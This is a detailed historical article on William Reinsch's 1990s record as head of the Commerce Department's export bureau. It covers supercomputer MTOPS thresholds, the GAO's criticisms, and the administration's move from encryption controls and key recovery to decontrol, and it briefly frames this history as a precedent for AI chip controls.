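# William Reinsch's 1990s record on encryption and supercomputer export controls, and its use as a precedent for AI chips

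## Reinsch's office and the rules he inherited

William Alan Reinsch (born 1946) is an American trade policy specialist who ran the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) from May 1994 to March 2001. The bureau, now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), licensed exports of dual-use items, which are products and technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and machine tools. During his tenure, the Clinton administration loosened controls on fast computers. It also loosened controls on encryption, after defending them for years. Before joining the bureau, Reinsch handled trade for Senator John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, from 1977 to 1991, and then for Senator Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat. In those jobs he worked on five revisions of the Export Administration Act, the statute he would later administer. He has since drawn on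 this experience in columns about chips, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and AI.

His ties to exporters are close. He left government in March 2001 and, according to the Stimson Center, became president of the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), a business association, the following month, staying until May 2016. *William A. Reinsch*, a profile by the Washington think tank ITIF, puts the council's membership at 300 companies and lists opposition to unilateral sanctions among its causes. His official biography at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *William Alan Reinsch*, shows that he also sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission from 2001 to 2016, so he was advising Congress on China while leading a lobby for multinational companies. He moved to CSIS, a think tank, in 2017, and until 2025 he also advised clients of the law firm Kelley Drye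 & Warren on matters including export controls. He retired from CSIS on March 29, 2026, though in a note to his column *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* he promises to keep writing. The business jobs all came after the decisions of the 1990s, so they bear mainly on how he now interprets those decisions, although the one-month gap between his government job and the NFTC may still make some readers suspicious.

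### How a dual-use licence worked

Many exports needed no application because the 1994 rules offered "general licences", standing permissions that any exporter could use. The rules also had "validated licences", which an exporter had to request. An exporter looked up the item on the Commerce Control List to see why it was controlled (national security, missile technology, nuclear proliferation, foreign policy) and which countries each reason covered. The same computer could go to one country without an application and need a full review for another.

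Commerce licensed only some exports. Erik Wemple, who edited a trade journal for exporters, described the other agencies' roles in the Washington Monthly in 2000: the State Department licensed munitions, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department handled nuclear items, and the Treasury ran embargoes. The Defense Department reviewed nearly every strategic application, whichever agency issued the licence. Wemple's article is a polemic for the Clinton policy, but his examples give a fair idea of why exporters complained. When one company applied to sell computers to a chocolate factory in Brazil, Defense withheld consent until the company gave assurances that nobody would divert the computers to nuclear weapons work.

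Conditions of that kind were a normal part of a licence, and they could lapse. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from that February, exporters and foreign buyers no longer had to honour the conditions on an old licence once the item became eligible for a general one. Raising a threshold therefore freed future sales and also released some buyers from promises about machines they already owned.

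The procedure for settling disagreements took its lasting form during Reinsch's tenure, in an executive order that Clinton signed in December 1995. The order gave Defense, State, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency the right to see any dual-use application. Each had 30 days to make a recommendation, and silence counted as no objection. If they disagreed, the case went to an Operating Committee, whose Commerce chair decided after hearing the others. A department that objected could appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which voted by majority, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president. The CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supplied information and advice but had no vote. The whole process could take no more than 90 days.

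Under this arrangement, Commerce made the first decision and agencies that disagreed had to escalate. Whether this was a sensible way to avoid paralysis or was biased towards exporters depends on how willing those agencies were to use a senior official's time on a single computer. The 90-day limit is still in force, and Reinsch uses it to judge his old bureau's current leadership in his 2026 column *Management Matters*. He cites a CSIS survey in which more than half of semiconductor respondents reported average reviews of over 180 days.

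When Reinsch arrived, House and Senate committees were pushing incompatible rewrites of the statute behind the export control system. According to a June 1994 report in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the new under secretary lamented that the administration was caught uncomfortably between them. Congress passed none of the rewrites. The act lapsed that August, and Clinton kept the regulations in force under emergency powers.

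### CoCom and its weaker successor

Export controls had also weakened a few weeks before Reinsch took office, when the members of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, dissolved it at the end of March 1994. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan had coordinated their controls through CoCom since 1949. It met in Paris and drew up lists of technologies to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. Its decisions had to be unanimous, so Washington could block an ally's sale of a listed item.

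Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has a common control list, but each member decides for itself what to license. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for present policy on China, describes Wassenaar as essentially a forum for exchanging information. The arrangement names no target countries, and its members include Russia but not China. Early on, Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison asserted in written questions to William Daley, Clinton's nominee for commerce secretary, that no existing regime worked as well as CoCom had. Daley defended the new arrangement in his replies, which the US government published as *Excerpt: Nominee Daley's Answers on Export-Control Issues*.

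Reinsch's bureau could no longer count on a licence refusal to keep goods from a buyer, because a German or Taiwanese supplier might fill the order. This was partly an old problem, since Taiwan had never belonged to CoCom. The US government could still refuse licences, but the case for refusing was weaker if the main effect was to send the sale to a foreign supplier.

Even at its strongest, CoCom failed to stop some sales. In 1987 American investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the milling machinery for quieter submarine propellers. The fastest computers also had a separate control arrangement. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) traces it to a 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan, then the only two serious suppliers. Early supercomputers were difficult to buy secretly because they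 were huge, few in number and dependent on the maker for support. So the end of CoCom probably mattered more for mid-range machines, which many countries could build, than for the fastest ones.

Reinsch reports in *Management Matters* that the Trump administration has since announced it will not implement the decisions of Wassenaar, the weaker body, or attend its meetings.

### MTOPS and the thresholds of 1993 and 1994

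The 1990s rules for controlling "fast" computers used a measure of speed called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The figure came from the machine's design, so nobody had to run a program to get it.

The bureau's February 1994 rule sets out the calculation in three steps. The exporter first finds how long each processing element takes to complete a basic operation. An element that finishes a floating-point addition (arithmetic on numbers with decimals) every hundredth of a microsecond has a rate of 100 million a second. The exporter then adjusts for word length, the number of bits the element handles at once, by multiplying the rate by (1/3 + word length/96). This factor is 1 for 64-bit arithmetic and two-thirds for 32-bit, so the element scores 100 MTOPS at 64 bits and about 67 at 32 bits.

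The last step combines the elements, with a discount, because processors working together lose some time to coordination:

Rating = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Here each TP is the score of one element, listed from fastest to slowest, and each C is the share of that score that counts. For elements that do not share memory but have fast enough links, C is 0.75 for the 2nd to the 32nd element, 0.60 for the 33rd to the 64th, 0.45 for the 65th to the 256th, and 0.30 beyond that. Three of the 100-MTOPS elements above rate 250 MTOPS, twenty rate 1,525, and sixty-four rate 4,345, although the scores of those sixty-four add up to 6,400.

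The rule had one important exclusion. Exporters did not have to add together the performance of computers connected only by an ordinary local or wide area network. Twenty such processors in a purpose-built cabinet counted as a supercomputer, but twenty workstations on an office network were rated separately. Upgrades raised a similar difficulty. Johnston quotes the American Electronics Association's complaint that a buyer could turn a mid-range workstation into a supercomputer like "a Lego set" by fitting a board with faster chips. The 1994 rule barred exporters from using one of the general licences for such parts only if they knew the parts would lift a machine over the threshold. MTOPS lasted until 2006, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with a measure in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point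 operations per second).

Accounts of the period often confuse two thresholds that applied at the start of the Clinton administration. Exporters needed a licence for computers starting at 12.5 MTOPS. Wemple equates that level with a common desktop running Intel's 486 chip, and says that more than a third of the $30 billion in annual overseas computer sales required a licence. At 195 MTOPS, a machine counted as a supercomputer and was subject to special safeguards. By the summer of 1993, manufacturers were preparing workstations of around 200 MTOPS on new Intel and Digital chips, which would legally count as supercomputers.

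In September 1993 the White House announced large increases in the export standard for supercomputers. Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, a news report from the time, notes that the figures were exactly what industry lobbyists had sought in six weeks of meetings with officials. The rules that took effect in February 1994 differed from those announced.

| Threshold (MTOPS) | Early 1993 | Announced September 1993 | Rule of February 24, 1994 |
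|---|---|---|---|
| Licence needed above | 12.5 | 194 at once; 500 if CoCom agreed | 260 for most destinations, China included; 500 or 1,000 for eligible countries |
| Counts as a supercomputer | 195 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Johnston writes that the administration raised the supercomputer definition to 2,000 in 1993, but that was only the announced figure. The legal figure was 1,500, because raising it to 2,000 needed the agreement of the other party to the supercomputer arrangement. The bureau stated in the rule that the United States was still seeking 2,000. Wemple's figure of 500 for the lower threshold is similarly flawed, because it was a proposal to CoCom.

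Reinsch was not responsible for this loosening, which relied on industry's figures and was under way before he had the job. An assistant secretary, Sue Eckert, signed the February rule, and Reinsch's nomination was still pending on the U.S. Senate calendar at the end of April. In mid-May, as he arrived, the bureau published another rule in the Federal Register (1994), under which it would look favourably on licence applications for computers of up to 1,500 MTOPS going to China and several groups of mostly former communist countries. His own first big change, the 1996 system that sorted countries into tiers, built on the rules as they then stood.

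### Why encryption counted as a munition

Reinsch had no authority over encryption software until the end of 1996, when Clinton transferred licensing of most of it to Commerce. After the Second World War, almost all buyers of cipher equipment were governments and armies, and in 1954 the United States put it on the Munitions List, alongside weapons. Encryption software was later treated the same way. The State Department licensed it under the arms export law, with technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. Arms law had no equivalent of the foreign availability test for dual-use items, which let exporters argue that a control was pointless because non-US suppliers offered enough of a comparable product.

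The classification served a real but unusual security interest. Officials worried about what a buyer might design on a supercomputer, but their concern with encryption was that the NSA would no longer be able to read what it protected, and an ordinary bank or a friendly government could cause that loss as easily as an enemy. Licensing was slow for sellers. The White House (1994) conceded that February that a licence could take weeks and that each shipment might require its own, and it promised faster procedures.

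The argument over which products to release was about key length. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If the cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try these values in turn, so each added bit doubles the work. The times below are for trying every key. On average, an attacker finds the right one halfway through.

| Key length | Possible keys | At a million keys a second | At a billion keys a second |
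|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,300 years | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years | about 10²² years |

In 1992 the NSA and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on quick export approval for products using certain 40-bit ciphers, presumably because the agency could live with keys that short. The concession lost value every year. A thousandfold gain in computing speed cancels about ten bits of key, so a limit fixed in bits protects foreign customers less and less as computers improve. Netscape later shipped its web browser in two editions, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. (The 512-bit and 1,024-bit figures that also appear in these rules refer to public-key systems such as RSA. An attacker breaks those by factoring a large number, which takes far less work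 than trying every key, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

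## The dispute over supercomputer exports

In October 1995 President Clinton announced that most fast computers could leave the United States without a licence. In *Statement on Reform of Computer Export Controls*, Clinton (1995) argued that licensing machines already on sale abroad cost American firms business without improving national security. Reinsch spent the next five years defending the policy against members of Congress and government auditors, who believed it was letting China and Russia buy machines that would help them design nuclear weapons.

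### The 1996 tiers

Reinsch's Bureau of Export Administration put the decision into force in January 1996. Its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) dropped the legal category of "supercomputer" and sorted every country into one of four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia | No limit |
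| 2 | South Korea, Southeast Asia, Poland, Hungary, South Africa, most of Latin America | 10,000 |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Vietnam, the Middle East | 7,000 for civilian buyers; 2,000 for military or weapons-related buyers |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Near-total embargo |

The bureau justified these numbers by saying that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available on world markets within two years, and that those of 10,000 or more had a significant number of strategic uses.

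In Tier 3, the exporter had to work out whether the buyer was civilian. A company that judged a Chinese customer to be civilian could ship a 6,000-MTOPS machine without seeking approval, as long as it kept a record of the sale.

Licence applications for high-performance computers (HPCs) fell from 459 in fiscal 1995 to 125 in fiscal 1997, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Approvals fell from 395 to 42. Over the same period, annual HPC exports rose from 301 to 3,330, even though the 1997 figure excludes machines below 2,000 MTOPS and the 1995 figure excludes only those below 1,500. GAO warned that the new rule might not explain all of these changes. Chips were also getting faster, so more ordinary machines counted as HPCs each year.

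The thresholds came largely from a study that Commerce and Defense had commissioned from Seymour Goodman and two colleagues at Stanford University. They concluded that American machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, that this level would reach 7,000 by 1997, and that many American security programmes ran on machines of about 7,000 MTOPS or of 10,000 and above. They defined controllability by how hard a machine was to track and how much government and industry were willing to pay to track it, and considered speed, size, price, ease of upgrading, the number sold and whether sales went through resellers. They also assumed that a model would escape control after two years on open sale, because owners start replacing it and the maker loses track of the old machines.

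The study does not support the 2,000 limit for military buyers, because it had concluded that computers below 4,000 could not be controlled. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the limit.

### Reinsch's case for controllability

Reinsch made his fullest defence of the export policy on September 16, 1998, before a subcommittee chaired by Thad Cochran, a Mississippi Republican. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs published the transcript as *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). Reinsch wanted the senators to judge the policy by controllability, meaning whether licensing can keep an item from a determined buyer, regardless of who makes the item.

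He told them the debate "should not be about the box; it should be about the chips". Factories around the world were making chips of roughly 500 MTOPS by the million, and manufacturers were producing 1,800-MTOPS chips in the tens of thousands. He had brought a new IBM chip, smaller than his fingernail, that would run at well over 2,000 MTOPS, enough for a single chip to exceed the limit for a military buyer in Tier 3.

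If chip performance doubled every 18 months, as Reinsch assumed, a fixed threshold would soon cover machines of a kind that had been well below it. A machine with four 500-MTOPS chips in August 1998 would rate 2,000 MTOPS if the processors' ratings were simply added. To pass 7,000 MTOPS, it would have to be 3.5 times as fast, which takes log₂(3.5) ≈ 1.8 doublings, or about 2.7 years. So by the spring of 2001, a four-processor machine of the same design would need a licence even for a civilian buyer in China. The official formula discounts every processor after the first, so under it the machine would start at 1,625 MTOPS and take about 3.2 years to pass the threshold.

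Reinsch also pointed to the number of machines in circulation. Makers had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, but only hundreds above that. He doubted that any control could work on a product sold in the thousands. His staff had searched the web and found dealers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering second-hand machines, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS. Buyers could also add processor boards to some computers rated below 1,000 or 2,000 MTOPS to bring them up to 5,000 or 6,000, sometimes without switching them off, or link cheap workstations into a cluster. He concluded that the government could not expect to stop a well-funded weapons organisation from secretly getting a machine much below 10,000 MTOPS.

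Reinsch thought that denying computing power would achieve little even if it were possible, because computing power was not a choke point, an input so necessary and hard to replace that a programme stops without it. American engineers had designed the tanks, aircraft, missiles and ships then in service on computers below 1,000 MTOPS. The designers of the nuclear arsenal had used less computing power than many 1998 workstations offered. Software skill, manufacturing technique, experience and good test data mattered more. He made exceptions for precise weather forecasting, fluid dynamics and the modelling of particles after an explosion or a chemical attack, which did need high speeds and which the policy tried to protect.

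His last argument was that if the computer makers went broke, the biggest loser would be the Department of Defense, "not the Chinese". Military orders made up less than a tenth of the companies' business, while exports brought in about half their revenue and paid for research that the Pentagon then used. This is a good argument for exporting computers in general, but a much weaker one for exporting them to Tier 3 countries, which took only 220 (5.5%) of the 3,967 HPCs that American firms exported between January 1996 and September 1997.

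### The Russian and Chinese sales

At an earlier hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls* (1997), Cochran had cited a statement by Russia's atomic energy minister that five American supercomputers were in Russia's leading nuclear weapons laboratories. Four came from Silicon Graphics, whose chairman had received a personal letter from Clinton in 1993 promising lighter controls. Another Silicon Graphics machine had gone to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which Cochran linked to work on long-range missiles and uranium enrichment. The academy advertised the machine as available to all of China's major scientific institutes.

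During the following year, GAO reported that exporters had illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

Reinsch replied that the Russian sales were outright violations, not the result of a gap in the rules. He was right about the law, and the guilty plea supports him. But the 1996 rule had left the seller alone to decide whether a Russian institute was civilian. Before the rule, such a sale would have required an application that several agencies could review.

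The Chinese sales were harder to call violations. By September 1997 China had bought 77 HPCs, more than any other Tier 3 country, and none needed an individual licence because the sellers had classed the buyers as civilian. Some officials and company staff told GAO that firms could not reliably tell civilian from military buyers in China. GAO did not examine how the buyers used the machines.

Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired the full committee, pointed out that the computers sold to China and India fell in the range that worried nuclear specialists. An Energy Department study of June 1998 had found that high-performance computers could help China's nuclear programme more than any other, especially under a test ban. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because they had just collected data from their nuclear tests.

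Reinsch answered that China needed perhaps four, five or ten machines for much of its weapons work, and could get that many with or without a licence. The Energy study gives him some support, finding that personal computers were adequate for the simple designs a new nuclear state could manage, and that test data mattered more than the machine. For countries that already had the data, though, a faster computer was worth having. The comparison with the American arsenal is also less reassuring than he made it sound, because American designers could check their calculations with nuclear tests.

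### The auditors' findings and his replies

GAO's broader criticism was of how the administration had reached its decision. It did not propose thresholds of its own.

GAO's main complaint about the Stanford study was a lack of evidence. Goodman's team had called machines uncontrollable without estimating the cost of controlling them, and their cut-offs were vague. For example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anything from 200 to several thousand. At the 1998 hearing, a GAO official added that the researchers admitted they had not met the terms of their own definition. Cochran asked whether a computer could become uncontrollable just because nobody wanted to pay to control it, and GAO's witness, Harold Johnson, agreed that one could read the study that way.

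Reinsch replied that "empiricism is in the eye of the beholder". He said that the researchers had confidential company data they could not publish, and that the market had since turned out as they predicted.

GAO also had an answer to his point about upgrades. Goodman's team described it in a follow-up paper of April 1998 as a proposal to review each machine at the highest speed it could reach, whatever its speed when shipped. GAO thought this would make upgradeable machines controllable again. The proposal would also have required licences for many modest computers, which is presumably why the industry would have disliked it.

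The two sides disagreed less about foreign supply than they seemed to. *Export Controls* (1998), a companion to the GAO report of the same name and date, found that American subsidiaries dominated sales abroad. Two of the three Japanese competitors had sold nothing to Tier 3 countries, and one German firm had made a few sales there. American exporters could not name any Tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign rival, although Clinton had justified the reform partly by saying that foreign competitors were winning major contracts.

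Reinsch agreed that these computers probably had no foreign availability in the statutory sense, but he rejected that test. He said GAO had given "the right answer to the wrong question", since a bomb programme does not need an industry that can compete with IBM. He also predicted that if Congress shut American firms out of a market, Korean, Taiwanese and European companies would be competing at the high end within 9 to 12 months. Nobody tested that forecast. That March, his department had weakened his position by telling Congress that the key to effective controls was to set them above the level of foreign availability. At the hearing, he said he objected to the concept only for computers.

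The most serious charge was that nobody had analysed the threat country by country. Officials had ranked countries on six criteria, such as their weapons programmes, their export controls and their relations with Washington, but had not asked what China or India would do with a computer of a given speed. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on this before the decision, but according to Commerce, decision-makers did not use it.

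Reinsch said the Defense Department had taken the threat into account. He conceded that the administration had worked "in reverse order", asking first what it could control and afterwards what was dangerous. In defense of this approach, he argued that an engineer can design a nuclear weapon on an office PC, so a study would find that exporting PCs harms security, but the government could do nothing about it.

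That reasoning holds for PCs, but less well for computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. The government was still choosing which buyers of those machines needed a licence, and a threat analysis might have changed its choice.

### Divided agencies

Critics often said that the policy showed Commerce putting sales ahead of security. Reinsch told the Senate that the plan Clinton adopted was the Defense Department's, and that the other agencies had dropped their own proposals and united behind it. In his 1995 statement, Clinton also credited a re-evaluation by Defense. Johnson agreed that Defense supported the plan, but called it an interagency product for which Defense had done some of the groundwork.

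In its letter to GAO, the Defense Department defended the decision and maintained that officials had considered the risks in 1995. But the department's own list of militarily critical technologies describes high-performance computing as an "enabling technology" for modern warfare, a description GAO quoted against the choke-point argument. Reinsch answered, fairly, that a technology can be enabling without being a choke point, but GAO noted that "choke point" was not a standard in American export law.

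Johnson testified that the State Department, the Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency all generally agreed with GAO. The written report suggests weaker support from the first two. Energy had no comments and deferred to Commerce and Defense on the Stanford study, while State objected only to how GAO had combined figures for China and Hong Kong. The arms control agency did agree with the substance. It also distanced itself from Commerce on foreign availability, saying that the United States helps create it by exporting computers and parts.

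### Congress steps in

By the time of the 1998 hearing, Congress had already restored some of the screening. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, passed in November 1997, required exporters to tell Commerce before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Agencies then had 10 days to demand a licence application. Commerce also had to visit every such machine after delivery. Before raising the 2,000 MTOPS level, the president had to report on the military uses of computers at the new level and the effect on national security, and wait six months while Congress reviewed the change, as GAO later set out.

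Reinsch said the 10-day system was working. Agencies objected to about 15 or 16% of notices, and many of those sales never came back as licence applications. He disliked the compulsory visits because his staff had to inspect machines that a trusted vendor had serviced two weeks earlier, and a six-week trip to see 20 computers could cost $30,000 to $40,000. Commerce was also falling behind on the visits. According to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, it had checked 104 of the 390 machines exported in fiscal 1998 that required one. Commerce reported every result as favourable, although inspectors could usually confirm only that a computer was where it should be, not how it was being used.

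China had refused such visits until June 1998, when it agreed to allow those its government approved. That did not satisfy the House select committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, which published its declassified report in May 1999. The report is best known for its finding that China had stolen American nuclear weapons secrets. The committee supported computer sales to China for commercial but not military use, and it wanted inspections without notice.

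Five weeks later the administration raised the thresholds anyway, in the first of four increases in 18 months. The figures below are in MTOPS.

| Announced | Tier 2 licence | Tier 3 licence, civilian | Tier 3 licence, military | Tier 3 advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | None; 2,000 under the 1997 law |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
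| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No limit | 85,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 |

Officials' reasons for the export threshold changed. In 1996 they argued that strategic uses were concentrated at 10,000 MTOPS and above. By 1999, according to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers*, the security agencies had decided that no definitive line separated militarily useful speeds from the rest, which left market availability as the basis for the threshold.

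The waiting period left each notice level outdated. According to the White House fact sheet *Export Controls on Computers* (February 2000), the 6,500 level took effect on January 23, 2000. Nine days later, Clinton announced a new level almost twice as high.

The August fact sheet, *Export Controls on Computers* (2000), finally explained why there had been separate civilian and military limits. Officials had believed that eight-processor machines were harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones, but no longer did. So even the military limit had depended on what a buyer could obtain, which fits Reinsch's account of the order in which officials asked questions.

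Ten days before Clinton left office, the White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) concluded that no effective way to control computer hardware remained, mainly because users could network large clusters of machines. The administration said it would prefer to remove most of the controls, asked Congress to repeal the notice and inspection rules, and wanted to keep controls on weapons-related software. The Bureau of Export Administration published the 85,000 limit on January 19, Clinton's last full day in office. GAO was still unpersuaded. LinuxSecurity's *GAO Knocks Computer Export Controls* quotes GAO official Susan Westin telling the Senate that the decision failed to address "all militarily significant uses" of computers at the new thresholds.

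### Whose predictions held up

Reinsch was right about the direction of the technology and, if anything, underestimated its speed. According to the technology journalist Dan Jones, a Pentium III chip was rated at 1,300 MTOPS by mid-1999, so a workstation with two of them exceeded the 1996 limit for military buyers. The White House reported in August 2000 that the chips in standard PCs had become sixteen times as fast since the 1995 decision took effect, which works out to a doubling about every 14 months.

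His claim that the market had confirmed the Stanford forecast by 1998 looks wrong. The study predicted that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by 1997, but in July 1999 the White House still put the uncontrollable level at 6,500. GAO's export figures also count against the claim, since only 268 of the 3,967 machines shipped by September 1997 rated between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, and more than half were below 3,000. The forecast seems to have been about two years early, which matters because the government had used it to relax controls on sales from 1996 onwards. GAO was therefore right to complain that the evidence was thin, even though the uncontrollable level soon rose past the thresholds GAO had worried about.

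There is much less evidence of harm. GAO said it could not judge whether the 1996 change had damaged national security. It asked the agencies for cases in which a country of concern had illegally upgraded an American machine, and they supplied none. This slightly weakens both sides' arguments, since Reinsch had argued that controls were futile because machines were easy to upgrade. The Energy study describes what HPCs could do for a weapons programme, but not how the 77 machines in China were used.

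The next administration continued this policy. In March 2002 the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) revised the computer controls again, citing "rapid technological advances".

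## Encryption: from defending controls to lifting them

Reinsch argued in the debate over computers that the government should not try to control goods it could not keep from a determined buyer, yet he spent almost three years defending encryption controls that critics attacked for that reason. In July 1999 he was still telling Congress that freeing encryption exports would jeopardise law enforcement and national security, and two months later the administration freed most of them.

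### Key recovery and the 1996 bargain

The administration wanted export controls to change the encryption Americans used as well as what foreigners could buy. No law limited the strength of encryption inside the United States. But Nunno (1998) explains in *Encryption Technology*, a briefing for Congress, that most software companies did not want to make a separate, weaker product for export, so the export rules affected both markets.

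The government preferred key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key and gives it to police who have legal authority to read the data. An early version, the Clipper chip of 1993, split each spare key between two government agencies, and industry refused to adopt it. Industry was barely more receptive to a second version, in which private parties held the keys. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export encryption of any strength if it had key recovery. For two years they could also export 56-bit products without it, provided they were developing key recovery and showed enough progress to renew their licence every six months. Companies that did not commit to developing key recovery remained limited to 40 bits.

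Clinton signed the order on November 15, and on December 30 a new regulation moved commercial encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to Commerce. The Justice Department gained an advisory role in licensing. The order declared that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, so exporters still could not use the foreign availability test, the usual basis for seeking decontrol.

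The 40-bit limit was already hard to defend. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by linking 250 computers. Later that year a group using thousands of computers found a 56-bit key in five months.

In *Administration Encryption Policy*, his March statement to a House subcommittee, Reinsch (1997) called the spread of strong encryption inevitable and said that key recovery worked with the market. His bureau had received almost 400 licence applications in two months, and twelve companies had submitted plans for key recovery products. In May he told the House International Relations Committee (1997) that 24 companies had now submitted plans and that the government had rejected none. Tom Parenty, security director at the software company Sybase, said at the same hearing that his company had waited almost two months for an answer. Sybase had offered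 key recovery only for stored files, with no outside keyholder, because it saw no demand for anything more.

### What the FBI and the NSA feared losing

The FBI feared that encryption would make warrants ineffective. Robert Litt of the Justice Department pointed out that police with a warrant can break down a suspect's door but cannot force open well-encrypted data. FBI Director Louis Freeh made this argument most fully in July 1999, in the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Encryption Policy* (1999). Judges had approved 1,329 orders for electronic surveillance in 1998, 72% of them in drug cases. Over four years, the share of the FBI's computer cases in which encryption or passwords caused trouble had risen from 2% to 20%. Ramzi Yousef, who planned to blow up eleven American airliners, left a laptop with encrypted files that took experts months to open.

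Critics replied that serious criminals would ignore export law and get strong encryption anyway. Litt answered that criminals keep using telephones even though everyone knows police can tap them. He argued that if key recovery became the normal design, most criminals would use it because it was what they had. This is plausible for ordinary criminals, but less so for Freeh's most alarming example, the Cali drug cartel, which employed its own software engineers.

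Key recovery did not help the NSA, which could not serve a court order on a foreign government. The agency wanted more time before encryption became widespread. Barbara McNamara, its deputy director, explained why in the House Judiciary Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (2000), the record of a March 1999 hearing. She conceded that terrorists could already get strong encryption, but said that most of the world outside governments and armies still communicated without it. She expected that to change once encryption was cheap, easy to use and backed by a reliable way of exchanging keys across borders. The agency also learned from licence reviews what companies were exporting, to whom and for what purpose. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre admitted to the House Armed Services Committee that he was trying to hold back a rising tide, and said he wanted to keep it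 from becoming a tidal wave.

Export controls suited the NSA's aim better than the FBI's. They could slow the spread of encryption abroad, but an American drug dealer could legally buy the strongest products at home. So in September 1997 Freeh told a Senate subcommittee that all encryption products made in or imported into the United States should have key recovery built in. Reinsch told a House committee the next day that Freeh was speaking for the FBI and not for the administration. But an administration draft bill with similar ideas, dated a week before Freeh's testimony, soon became public. Gore's office called it technical assistance that Congress had requested. After that, critics had some reason to doubt Reinsch's assurances that key recovery would stay voluntary.

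### The case against the controls

At the May 1997 hearing, John Gage, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, showed members websites in Finland and Croatia where anyone could download strong encryption code. An American who downloaded a file and sent it back would be breaking the law. Sam Gejdenson, a Connecticut Democrat, thought a decent mathematician with a laptop could write good encryption, whereas fast computers took clean rooms and advanced technology to build. According to a survey that Nunno cites, 29 foreign countries offered 653 encryption products by September 1997, and 275 of them used the 56-bit American standard, DES.

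William Crowell, then the NSA's deputy director, replied that a strong cipher does not make a system secure. A browser with 128-bit encryption protects a connection without telling the user who is at the other end, so electronic commerce also needs trusted bodies to certify people's keys. Parenty agreed that such bodies were needed but pointed out that they do not have to keep copies of anyone's key. The administration's witnesses often presented certification and key recovery as a package, which made key recovery look more necessary than it was.

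Businesses wanted spare keys for stored files, since an employee might lose a key or leave with it. They had much less use for spare keys to e-mails and calls, because people can resend a failed e-mail or call again. Police wanted access to both. Bob Goodlatte, the Virginia Republican who sponsored the bill to free encryption exports, warned that a system holding billions of keys would attract hackers and terrorists. He and his allies argued that encryption prevented more crime than it hid, by protecting bank transfers, medical records and power plants.

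Some outside experts took a position between the two sides. In 1996 the National Research Council advised the government to experiment with key escrow, the older name for key recovery, but not to promote it aggressively. It also recommended relaxing export controls gradually without abolishing them. Stephen Walker, whose company carried out the survey of foreign products, believed key recovery run by users could end the dispute. He also had a business interest in it, because his company had permission to export such a system to Royal Dutch Shell.

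Estimates of the commercial damage were speculative. One study put the cost of the controls at $35 billion to $96 billion over five years, but that range included slower growth in other industries and savings that companies would miss. The German company that critics cited most often, Brokat, sold only home banking products, according to Crowell.

### A divided Congress

Goodlatte's bill, the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, would have ended licensing for most generally available products and banned mandatory key recovery. It would also have made it a crime to use encryption to hide a felony. Five House committees considered it in 1997 and produced five different versions.

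| Committee | What it did to the bill |
|---|---|
| Judiciary | Approved it with modest changes |
| International Relations | Extended it to more products; voted 22–13 against letting the president refuse licences on security grounds |
| National Security | Voted 45–1 to let the president set the maximum strength for export |
| Intelligence | Required products sold in the United States after January 2000 to give police immediate access |
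| Commerce | Voted 35–16 against controls on domestic use; added a centre to help police with encryption |

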